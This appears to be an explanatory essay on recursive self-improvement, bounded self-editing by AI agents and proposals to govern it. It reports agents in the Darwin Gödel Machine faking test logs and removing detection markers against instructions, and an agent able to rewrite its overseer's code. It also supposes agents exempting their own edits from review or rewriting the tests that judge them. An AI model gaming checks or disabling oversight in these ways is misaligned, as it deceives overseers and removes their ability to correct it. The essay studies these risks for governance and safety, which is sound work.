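Sakana AI, a Japanese company, tried bounded self-editing with the Darwin Gödel Machine, which it built with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia. The agents edited themselves in an isolated environment, under human supervision and with limited web access, and an archive recorded every change. Some agents tended to fake their work. One wrote a log that appeared to show its code passing tests it had never run, and later relied on that log as proof that the code worked. The researchers then devised a score for such faking and told the system to improve its score.

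Many of the resulting edits addressed the problem, but in some cases the agent removed the markers the researchers used to detect fake tool use, despite explicit instructions not to. One such version got a perfect score. The researchers caught the removals because they could trace every change.

The builders can point to this result as evidence that self-editing produced real repairs and that the archive exposed the bogus ones. Their critics can reply that the access which lets an agent mend a check also lets it disable one. The most important fact seems to be that the markers were where the agent could edit them. Its self-editing wasn't properly bounded in that respect, and the argument from repair is sound only where the agent cannot edit the measure of success.

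The case for bounded self-editing also doesn't establish that an agent needs permission to install the repairs it writes. If an engineer reads the proposed fix and applies it, the company gets nearly all the benefit and loses a few hours.

### Research that needs no self-editing

The last argument is that people who focus on self-edits may miss AI systems that build better AI systems without editing themselves.

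In one small example, Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, tried autoresearch, a tool by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that lets an agent experiment on a model unattended. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 37 experiments overnight and improved the model's performance by 19%. The agent was working on a separate model and did not need to change itself.

AI companies do this on a far larger scale. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, and that nearly all of it will be AI. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what "self" refers to in "recursive self-improvement" and describes an assessment of Anthropic by the evaluator METR. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved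 as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, writes that many of the people most worried about runaway AI expect AI to soon automate most of the work of building better AI, creating a feedback loop that dramatically speeds up progress. Their definition of the danger doesn't include an agent editing its own notes and scripts.

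The best reply is that people can monitor both self-editing and automated AI research. Logging self-edits takes little effort, and the signs of automated research are hard to interpret. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls for better indicators of this automation but warns that new data may not settle whether progress will accelerate or level off. Self-editing and automated research also overlap, since a coding agent that improves its own tools at an AI company may well use them to build the next model.

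Unlike the other arguments, this one doesn't depend on self-editing being bounded. Automated research would deserve attention even if every invoice agent had full access to its own code. But the argument shows only that self-editing matters less than automated research, and an agent that can rewrite its own tests while it builds a successor is a problem whichever of the two we call it.

### Whether the position denies the risk

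None of the five arguments depends on the belief that people will keep control of AI. Someone who expects automated research to cause a catastrophe could accept all five and conclude that the Beijing red line should not cover small self-edits.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and deny part of the risk. They don't expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because of bottlenecks outside the system. But they concede in a footnote to their 2025 guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens.

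They have also given the possibility more attention since then. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement arrives, and said it was worth taking seriously but not worth losing sleep over. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Its first listed question is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They too want early warnings, and are looking for them in what agents can do on long, open-ended research tasks.

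In the September note, Narayanan objected to a research process that runs as a closed loop. He argued that people don't have to take part in every task as long as they can oversee the whole process at enough points. "Full" recursive self-improvement could remove those points, which makes it a better target for regulation than computing power.

By that standard, a small self-edit can be cause for concern if it removes a point of oversight, even if it doesn't make the agent more capable, though Narayanan doesn't draw this conclusion. If the invoice agent added a line exempting its own changes from review, that would be a reason to stop the agent and find out why it did so, even though the edit would be readable, the weights would be frozen and no research would be going on.

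## The case for judging self-editing by its conditions

Most people on either side of the dispute would want to stop an invoice agent that exempted its own changes from review, but hardly anyone would stop one that saved a note about Swiss francs. People who hold the middle position think the difference lies in the circumstances of the edit, such as who approved it and whether anyone can undo it.

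### Who holds this position

In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) started a research programme on managing the risks from recursive self-improvement, with an initial grant of $875,000. Its announcement, *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), points out that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the programme's leader, Krystal Jackson, asks how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The second question assumes that some configurations don't need them. IST's partner is the Future of Life Institute, whose own declaration would rule out self-improving designs altogether, so people who want a ban can evidently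 still work on which conditions call for stronger safeguards.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* states the position most clearly. It proposes stronger safeguards the more of the system an update can change, the longer its effects last and the further they can spread. In *How to govern self-improving AI*, Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) would let an AI system do routine research at full speed but require a written case and a human signature before it changed the training of the next model or the evaluations that judge it.

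Others name a single trigger, as some company policies and legal proposals now do. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers secure their critical software against theft, including theft by AI systems, if rapid autonomous improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that Anthropic wants AI companies to get ready to slow down together if models start to build the models that replace them, and that it counts itself among those companies.

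### Six variables

These proposals don't share one list of conditions, but they mostly cover six variables: who starts the edit, which layer it changes, who approves it, whether people can undo it, whether it passes to other systems, and how fast edits come compared with human review.

An engineer who asks an agent for a faster currency converter knows what the new tool should do, and will probably notice if it does something else. When the agent starts the edit, nobody has an expectation to compare the result with, and perhaps nobody knows there is a result to look at. Requests also keep the number of edits down, because people can only ask for so many. (An unrequested edit may also be evidence about the agent.)

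The layer matters because some parts of a system affect much more of its behaviour than others. A note about one supplier affects that supplier's invoices, while a change to the scaffold can affect every task. Tests need particular care because one bad change to a test can let many bad edits through. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* would allow a coding agent to propose new skills but not to modify security tests or expand its own permissions. Tallam says the most consequential threshold is the point where an agent's own outputs become data that reshapes its weights. From then on, the agent may learn increasingly from material it selected itself and less from outside correction.

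Approval is most useful when the approver is independent of whatever proposed the edit. An agent that checks its own work can repeat the mistake it made in the edit. A second model may miss the same mistake, because models can share blind spots. Ginns and colleagues therefore want a monitoring model from a different company to approve every edit that isn't routine. For changes to the tests or to the procedure that produces edits, *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* goes further and requires an approver that the edit cannot modify or replace.

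Whether people can undo an edit is a separate question from whether the edit works. *EvoUndo* (2026) notes that developers usually validate self-edits with benchmarks and similar tests, which can show that a change improves the agent without showing that anyone can remove its lasting effects. Tallam repeated the experiment with stored memories in a pilot with 240 answers from two small models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. After the old self-description was restored, the answers still differed in meaning from the untouched agent's answers by almost 80% as much, on average, as they had before the restoration. The cause is unclear, because the memories were generic technical notes that the agent hadn't written, and Tallam concedes that almost any change to what a model reads might shift its answers that much. Restoring files also can't recover money that an invoice agent has already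 paid out.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* gives an example of inheritance. Two coding agents find the same trick for getting around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps nothing. The other saves it as a skill, scores well with it and uses it again, and then somebody trains a new model on records of that work. Deleting the skill now fixes that agent but not the new model. Staff would first have to find out which systems had inherited the trick, which they can do only if someone recorded where each skill and piece of training data came from.

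Speed affects whether the other safeguards have time to work. In *Delayed Neutrons*, Pesce (2026) compares self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor. A small share of the neutrons in a reactor appear seconds late, which slows the chain reaction enough for people to control it. Pesce argues that self-improvement is governable only because of similar delays, and that those delays are eroding. Suppose an agent makes 40 edits a day and staff can review 25. After 20 days, 300 edits are waiting, so staff won't get to that day's edits for another 12 days. By then the agent will have made 480 more, some of which may depend on a bad edit.

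The variables also interact. Tallam's formula for governance load multiplies its factors, so a layer that people can completely reverse scores zero no matter how often it changes. This is reasonable for the invoice agent's notes, but it can mislead, because people can only reverse an edit once they notice it, and the ability to reverse it helps little if nobody reads the log for two weeks.

### A coding agent in six steps

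In this example, a coding agent at a company that trains its own models goes through six arrangements over about a year. Bold type marks what changed from the row above, and the numbers are invented.

| What the agent does | Who starts the edit | Layer | Who approves | How to undo it | Who inherits it | Edits a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves notes | Agent | Memory | Nobody | Delete the note | Nobody | 5 |
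| Rewrites its tools on request | **Engineer** | **Tools** | **Engineer** | **Restore the old tool** | Nobody | **2** |
| Edits its scaffold with approval | **Agent** | **Scaffold** | Engineer | **Restore the scaffold and check the memories** | Nobody | 2 |
| Edits its scaffold without approval | Agent | Scaffold | **Nobody** | **Also check later edits that built on it** | Nobody | **40** |
| Changes the tests that judge it | Agent | **Tests** | Nobody | **Recheck every edit the new tests passed** | Nobody | 40 |
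| Helps train its successor | Agent | **Successor's training code** | Nobody | **Retrain or withdraw the successor** | **The successor** | 40 |

The notes are reminders, for example that the software won't start unless the database is running. If one is wrong, staff can delete it and check the few jobs the agent did after writing it.

When engineers begin asking for new tools, the edits reach a more powerful layer, but the arrangement becomes safer in other ways, because a person now asks for each change and reads the code before the agent uses it. An engineer who doesn't like the new tool can keep the old one. These edits may well be less risky than the notes were, though a ranking by layer alone would rate them as riskier.

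Next the agent starts proposing changes to its own scaffold. An edit can now change how the agent handles every job, and the idea for it no longer comes from a person. But the engineer can still reject the edit before it takes effect.

Then the company stops requiring an engineer's approval. The agent can now make more than two edits a day, because waiting for an engineer had limited it. Staff can still read the log, restore last week's version, take away write access or switch the agent off. But they can no longer prevent a bad edit, only repair it. This changes the risk substantially, even though the agent has not gained access to any new layer.

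Once the agent can change its tests, its own edits influence which later edits survive. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* suggests measuring the effect of such selection as

$$\Delta = \sum_k p_k r_k - \sum_k q_k r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the risk of candidate edit $k$, $q_k$ its share of the proposals and $p_k$ its share after selection. If the agent proposes two edits equally often, one of which leads to harmful actions 10% of the time and the other 30%, the average risk is 20%. A test that always picks the riskier edit raises it to 30%, so $\Delta$ is 0.10. The agent has proposed nothing worse than before, and the harm comes entirely from the choice. Staff can detect this if they have kept a copy of the old tests where the agent can't write to it, because they can run those tests on saved versions from before and after the change. Without that copy, they can't tell whether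 a rising score means a better agent or an easier test.

When the agent helps to train its successor, restoring the agent's own files no longer undoes everything it did. People can still hold back the new model, examine it with tests the agent has never touched, or retrain it from clean data, which is expensive. After release they can withdraw it, unless they have published the weights, in which case other people have copies.

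A company need not take these steps in order. At an AI company, an agent might help train a successor while engineers approve each of its changes and keep the tests locked. Another agent, working on a small payroll program, might rewrite its own tests every night. Someone who judged by the layer would worry more about the first agent. By the six variables, people have less control over the payroll agent, though it can probably do less damage. The variables describe only control, so an assessment also has to cover what the system could do if control failed.

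### When no step looks decisive

The coding agent example is simplified, since a company is unlikely to go from two edits a day to forty overnight. Engineers who read every change start to skim the short ones, then read only one change in five, then only a monthly summary, and it is hard to say when the conditions become dangerous.

Some supporters of the middle position describe the problem themselves. Tallam expects self-modifying agents to fail mainly through "compositional drift", in which reasonable updates add up to behaviour that nobody authorised. In *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026), IST says that people would lose control of AI "gradually, and then suddenly", a phrase it borrows from Hemingway's line about bankruptcy.

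The usual reply to arguments from gradual change is that a line can be useful even if its exact position is arbitrary. Driving at 51 km/h is hardly more dangerous than driving at 50, but a town still needs a speed limit. The reply works for the pace of edits, which people can count, but less well for the quality of review, because a log shows that an engineer clicked "approve" but not whether they read the code.

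Some of the variables are binary. The agent either has permission to write to the test files or it doesn't, and the company either requires a signature before it trains a successor or it doesn't. People who worry about gradual change have good reason to set the firmest limits on these variables, because someone has to take a deliberate step to cross them.

Measuring from a fixed starting point helps with changes that really are gradual. Suppose a company accepts any edit that changes no more than 2% of the agent's answers to a standard set of questions. If each edit changes a different 2%, fifty edits can pass and leave no answer the same. A rule that compares each version with the original and allows a total change of 10% would stop the sixth edit. But most changes in a useful agent are improvements, so people will want to reset the starting point now and then, and every reset allows some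 drift.

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tested an automatic limit on drift. A small open model went through up to 20 rounds of improvement on each of 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness. An index combined changes in the meaning, wording, structure and statistical distribution of the model's output, and a run stopped if the index passed 0.44 or another alarm went off. Coding scores rose by 18%, and average drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. On the truthfulness questions, separate checks found 170 violations, more than half of them fabrications, even though average drift there was also below the limit. A general measure of drift therefore can't replace tests for particular harms. The rounds also appear to have revised the model's answers, not the model or its scaffold, so the experiment provides little evidence about edits that last.

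Testing edits one at a time can also miss dangerous combinations. An agent may be safe with either a new tool or new permissions but unsafe with both. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* lists this as an open problem. Until someone solves it, staff have to retest the whole agent from time to time, even if each edit looked harmless.

### Conditions under commercial pressure

The other objection is that companies will abandon the conditions when they become expensive. *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), a column on the Chinese business site Huxiu, argues that without outside constraints, competition leaves companies little incentive to slow down. It adds that no leading AI company had yet voluntarily slowed model development because of risk warnings.

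In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) analyses the decision to start recursive self-improvement as a game between parties who face the same choice. Human review of agents' edits creates a similar problem on a smaller scale. Suppose review slows each of two rival companies by a tenth. If both review edits, neither falls behind. But each can get ahead by quietly dropping review, or avoid falling behind if the other has already dropped it. So both may drop it, which would leave them level again but with less control over their agents.

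One possible answer is that review doesn't slow companies down. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) argues that building AI to do research with people, instead of without them, would be faster and safer. If that were right, companies would keep people involved out of self-interest. But this is a forecast, and the amount of research companies already hand over to AI suggests that many don't expect it to come true.

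Ginns and colleagues have a more convincing answer: take the decision away from the company. In their design, an AI research system can act only through a gateway, ordinary software that permits approved operations, records each action and keeps a copy of the record outside the company. Any of several monitors can freeze the work at once, but only a person on an external review panel can release it, so a manager with a deadline couldn't switch the safeguard off. When Ginns and colleagues worked through five hypothetical incidents, the design stopped three before they took effect. They acknowledge that part of the design depends on companies being willing or legally required to let a competitor's model monitor their work.

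Commercial pressure threatens a ban at least as much. Ginns and colleagues point out that a moratorium would need the agreement of every leading developer in every major jurisdiction and a way to verify it, and they don't expect such an agreement. But a breach of a ban is easier to recognise. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on an edit that used to take ten minutes hasn't visibly broken any rule, and an external panel might not find out. Auditors could check for this by slipping faulty edits into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch, much as airports test their screeners with images of weapons.

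## Whether bounded self-edits add up to runaway improvement

Suppose a company keeps all its safeguards in place, and its coding agent still gets a little better every week by editing its own scaffold. The gains might shrink until the edits hardly matter, or each gain might make the next one larger, as Good and Yudkowsky expected. They had no way to test this, but since 2023 several research groups have built systems that rewrite parts of themselves and measured how much they improve.

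### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with one simple coding agent, made up of a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a scaffold with two tools. One tool ran computer commands, and the other could view or replace only whole files. The system then repeated the following cycle.

1. It picks a parent from an archive, which at first holds only the original agent. Agents with high scores have a better chance, and agents that already have many working offspring have a worse one, but no agent's chance is ever zero.
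2. The parent goes through the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes one new feature for itself.
3. The parent receives this proposal as if it were an ordinary programming job and carries it out on its own code. The result is a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a coding test. It gets 10 tasks at first, 50 more if it can still edit code, and on the main benchmark another 140 if it is among the best so far.
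5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

A low score doesn't keep an agent out of the archive. This was useful because two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead makes the change and tests the result.

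The gains could compound because self-editing is a programming job. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent with a better way of inspecting a codebase can use it both on other people's bugs and on its own scaffold.

### How much of the gain came from self-improvement

The run took about two weeks and 80 iterations, each of which produced one agent. The best score on SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix real problems in open-source Python projects, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of smaller programming tasks in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were sensible and ordinary: the best agents could view selected lines of a file, replace a single passage, make several attempts at a task and have another model choose the best one.

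Zhang and colleagues also ran weakened versions of the system, which provide better evidence about compounding than the headline score does. In one version, the original agent wrote every edit, so the agents it produced could get better at fixing bugs but the editor never improved. That version still reached 39% on SWE-bench. So 19 of the 30 points gained required no recursion, and only the other 11 depended on improved agents making the next improvements.

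Those 11 points are real evidence that self-edits can build on each other. With the original agent as permanent editor, progress tapered off early, and only 32.5% of the new agents could still edit code. In the full system 51.3% could. (Nearly half of the full system's self-edits therefore broke the agent.)

The search method mattered as much. A version without the archive, which always built on the latest working agent, reached 23%, because one bad edit handicapped every agent built after it. A version that always chose the highest-scoring parent reached 39.7%. People wrote the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the agents couldn't change them.

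The gains carried over to other models unevenly. On SWE-bench, the original agent scored 19.0% with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the best evolved agent scored 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. On Polyglot, where the researchers had tested the agents with o3-mini throughout the run, the evolved agent beat the original by only about one point on either Claude model. The original agent scored 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, slightly more than the evolved agent scored with o3-mini, so swapping the model would have achieved as much as 80 rounds of self-editing.

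The design assumes that an agent with a better test score is also better at improving itself. But according to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), the developers of a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, found that an agent's current score doesn't always match its potential for further self-improvement. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine instead guides its search with a measure taken over whole family lines of agents.

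### Four other systems

Other groups have left different parts of the loop open to editing.

| System | What it could edit | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer (2023) | The program that improves programs, including itself | Model weights |
| SICA (2025) | Its whole codebase | Model weights, rule for choosing the next editor |
| SEAL (2025) | Its weights, through training data and settings it writes | Training method, reward, outer training loop |
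| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Its own code | Model weights, archive rules, choice of parents |
| Hyperagents (2026) | Its own code and its procedure for making edits | Model weights, tasks, scoring, choice of parents in the main experiments |

The Self-Taught Optimizer begins with a short program that prompts a language model for better versions of other programs and keeps the good ones. The researchers then apply the program to itself. The test problems were small algorithmic puzzles, so the results provide little evidence about agents that do a programmer's job.

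Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, tried something closer to ordinary software work. In their system, SICA, the best agent so far writes the next one. Over 15 iterations, at a cost of about $7,000, its score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to 53%. The score fluctuated along the way, with 47% at the ninth iteration, 27% at the thirteenth and 53% at the fourteenth. With only 50 tasks, chance can easily move a score by seven points.

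SICA made little progress on difficult mathematics and science questions. The reasoning model inside it could already answer most of them, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added scaffolding interrupted the model's own reasoning. A second model, the "overseer", checked on the agent every 30 seconds by default and could cancel its work. But the agent could rewrite the overseer's code, so its self-editing wasn't properly bounded by the usual tests of scope.

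SEAL, the method presented in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), changes a model's weights. The model read a passage of text and wrote out its implications. A training program then trained the model on these notes and asked it questions without showing it the passage again. When the new weights led to better answers, an outer loop reinforced the kind of notes that had produced them. The model reached 47.0% accuracy, compared with 33.5% for a model trained on the passage alone. On a small set of visual puzzles, 72.5% of the model's self-edits led to a correct answer, up from 20% before it was trained to write them. But the researchers had selected puzzles that the model could solve with the right training settings, and settings designed by people still did better.

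SEAL gives a model only limited control over edits to its own weights, though such editing sounds like the most radical of these cases. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program. In both studies, however, the model could only supply training data and a few settings to an update method that people had fixed.

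*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, is the most direct test of compounding. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents couldn't edit the handwritten step that turned test results into instructions for the next edit. *Hyperagents* put the whole improvement procedure inside the program that the agent could edit. The researchers let the system evolve on two tasks, predicting which papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for a simulated robot. They then froze the evolved improver and gave it 50 attempts to build an agent for the unfamiliar task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

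The agents built by the evolved improver reached a score of 0.63, while the original improver's agents stayed at zero. Almost all of the benefit came from the improver. When the researchers transferred only the evolved task agent and kept the original improver, the gain was 0.10. So the system had learned something general about how to improve agents, such as keeping a record of which changes had helped. The comparison with zero exaggerates the improver's skill, though, because the starting agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format, and part of the gain came from fixing that.

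Zhang and colleagues then let the improvers keep editing themselves for 200 iterations. Those with the head start reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Strong compounding should have widened the gap, but the improvers without the head start almost caught up. However, gains get harder near the top of the scale, which would hide some compounding. On Polyglot, the editable procedure did no better than the handwritten one. The researchers write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

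### The arithmetic of compounding

Suppose the first round of edits makes an agent better by $g$, and every later round gains $q$ times as much as the round before it. After $n$ rounds the total gain is

$$g + gq + gq^2 + \dots + gq^{n-1} = g\,\frac{1 - q^n}{1 - q}$$

If $q$ is below 1, then $q^n$ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches $g/(1-q)$. With $g = 10$ points and $q = 0.7$, the gains are 10, 7, 4.9, 3.4 and so on, and the total approaches about 33 points. More than 80% of that comes in the first five rounds.

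If $q$ is 1, the formula no longer applies, and the agent gains 10 points every round forever. If $q$ is above 1, each gain is larger than the last. With $q = 1.1$, the total is about 159 points after ten rounds and more than 11,000 after fifty.

The threshold for unlimited growth is $q = 1$, but a loop just below it can still produce large gains. The same first gain of 10 points leads to a total of 100 if $q$ is 0.9, and 1,000 if $q$ is 0.99. Showing that $q$ is below 1 therefore rules out unlimited growth, but not growth large enough to be dangerous.

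Estimating $q$ from the experiments is hard. SICA's best score so far rose in four steps, by 5, 16, 9 and 6 points. Each of the last two steps was roughly 0.6 times the size of the one before, and if that continued, only about 9 more points would follow. But the scores are noisy, and the steps came at irregular intervals. More importantly, scores can't exceed 100%, so gains in percentage points must eventually shrink even if the agent's underlying ability is growing explosively.

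The frozen model is a better reason to expect $q$ to fall below 1 in these systems. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it inherently limits the Darwin Gödel Machine, though they leave open whether a longer run would bring further gains. A stronger model starts a new series, with a new $g$ and perhaps a higher $q$, so a company that upgrades every few months could see rapid progress for years without any one series running away.

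### A condition for runaway growth

In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) give a condition for growth that runs away in the strictest sense. Let $I$ be a system's capability, $a$ a positive constant and $p$ the strength of the feedback. If capability grows at least as fast as

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = a\,I^{p}$$

with $p$ above 1, then it becomes infinite in a finite time, no later than

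$$T = \frac{I(0)^{1-p}}{a\,(p-1)}$$

Suppose capability $I$ grows at the rate $dI/dt = aI^p$. If $p$ is 1 or less and $a$ stays bounded, capability can't become infinite in a finite time. Starting from $I = 1$ with $a = 0.5$ a year, it becomes infinite in two years if $p = 2$ and in 20 years if $p = 1.1$. If $p = 1$, it stays finite but still grows about 22,000-fold in 20 years.

This condition is stricter than $q > 1$. A constant $q$ above 1 produces exponential growth, which corresponds to $p = 1$. Capability becomes infinite in finite time only if $q$ itself keeps rising. No real system becomes infinite, so the result means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the equation stops it. Jafari and colleagues derive ceilings from electrical power, memory and bandwidth.

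Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tries to determine from data on recent progress whether AI research meets this condition. The model covers AI research as a whole, with the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power held fixed, and it separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks.

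Simpler models treat the two as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year students could replace any star researcher. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible, and argues that an explosion needs both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do hold everything up. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks. The returns on the two are

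$$r_E = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta}, \qquad r_C = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\,\beta}$$

where $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and $\lambda$ how much of any extra research effort survives duplication. Better AI raises efficiency at a rate $\eta$ and shrinks the share of human-only tasks at a rate $\mu$, while $\sigma$ measures how easily one research task can stand in for another. Progress accelerates on its own only if both returns exceed 1.

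Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both estimates are above 1, though the one for efficiency is only slightly above. An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations that drew each input from its range of uncertainty.

That is close to even odds, and it mostly reflects uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress, for which existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress exploded, while 85% of those with the fastest fifth did. The calculation also assumes that recent rates of return will persist, so it is a weak guide to a research process that AI has mostly taken over.

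### Compute as a brake

Tadepalli's model counts only the computing power needed to run AI researchers. It leaves out what they would need for experiments and for training new models. People who doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen often point to these needs, because extra researchers don't help much if they all have to wait for the same chips.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) turns this into a question about substitution. Let $K$ be the computing power available for research and $L$ the amount of thinking that people and AI systems put in. With equal weights, which are only for illustration, research effort is

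$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\kappa-1}{\kappa}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\kappa-1}{\kappa}}\right)^{\frac{\kappa}{\kappa-1}}$$

where $\kappa$ says how easily thinking can replace computing power. Suppose AI multiplies $L$ by a thousand while $K$ stays the same. If $\kappa$ is 2, research effort rises about 266-fold, because researchers can plan better and run fewer experiments. If $\kappa$ is 0.5, it doesn't even double, and no amount of further thinking would get it past that point.

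The argument that limited computing power would slow self-improvement is strongest for training new frontier models. Zhang and colleagues would like agents to rewrite their own training scripts one day, but left this out of the Darwin Gödel Machine partly because training a model takes so much computing power. Chips, power stations and data centres also take time to build. Tadepalli therefore treats computing power as fixed, since an intelligence explosion could be over before much new supply arrived.

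This argument has two weaknesses. First, better algorithms let researchers do more with the chips they have, and Tadepalli finds that this loop is close to the threshold for runaway improvement. Second, a limit on computing power may take effect only after AI has advanced a long way.

Editing scaffolds is so cheap that compute hardly limits it. SICA's entire run cost less than many companies spend on a conference. Such agents are limited instead by relying on a model whose weights stay fixed, and that limit disappears when AI helps build the next model.

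### Anthropic's figures

The most detailed public account of AI helping to build AI is *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company calls the May figure conservative because its attribution method misses some of Claude's work. It also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

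A fixed test gives a cleaner comparison. Anthropic gives each new model code for training a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

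Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a speedup of real training. The number depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so it is informative only when compared with the results of other models or of a person on the same task. People also chose the goal and the measure of success, and Anthropic still finds large gaps in Claude's judgement in that part of research.

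In another experiment that illustrates those gaps, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had led a project off course and asked models what they would have done next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how things turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. But when the company repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The models are evidently useful for catching mistakes, but they are far from improving on a good researcher's best choices.

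Anthropic reports that faster coding has made human review of code a new bottleneck. It cites Amdahl's law, under which the steps that haven't sped up limit the overall gain. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. This may relieve the bottleneck, but it means Claude checks a great deal of code that Claude wrote.

### Self-editing or successor-building

Anthropic's staff trained Mythos Preview as a new model, with a great deal of help from Claude, and the rise from 3 to 52 compares different models on the same task. Opus 4 did not edit itself, so this is successor-building. Some of the merged code presumably belongs to the scaffolds that Claude runs in, and those changes would be self-edits, but the published figures don't separate them.

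Anthropic also defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. It says this hasn't happened and isn't inevitable. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, co-author of the company's account, on the possible next step, in which each version of Claude builds its successor without people. In Anthropic's September figures, AI leads about a quarter of the work under human supervision, which is still well short of that.

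The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 50% on SWE-bench after eighty rounds of self-editing. Anthropic notes that successive generations of models went from the low single digits to nearly full marks on the same benchmark in roughly two years. This supports the objection that people who watch only for self-edits will miss the faster improvement between model generations.

Whether that improvement feeds on itself is less clear. One sign would be a shrinking doubling time, since a steady one means ordinary exponential growth. Anthropic says that the length of task AI can complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. That is acceleration, on a measure with no upper limit. But the three examples it gives from its own models don't show this acceleration. Task length grew by a factor of more than 20 in one year, from four minutes to an hour and a half, and by a factor of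 8 in the next, to twelve hours. Three models are too few to overturn a longer trend, but they are a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

Even a real acceleration could have other causes, such as larger budgets, more chips and more researchers. The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers separated these effects by rerunning the experiment with an editor that never improved, which still produced 19 of the 30 points gained. Anthropic's figures include no such comparison. To make one, a company would have to build part of a new model twice, once with its latest AI and once with last year's, using the same people and chips.

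## What theory says about goals under self-modification

The experiments with self-editing agents mostly measured ability. The researchers chose the goal, usually a high score on some test, and the agents searched for better ways to reach it. A system that can freely change its own implementation could also change its goal. Omohundro argued informally that a capable system would protect its goal, and several theorists have since examined this claim for idealised agents. The claim holds for some of these agents, but others would discard their goals as soon as they could.

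In this work a goal is a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible course of events. The agent takes whichever action leads to the highest expected number. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions.

### Proof before every edit

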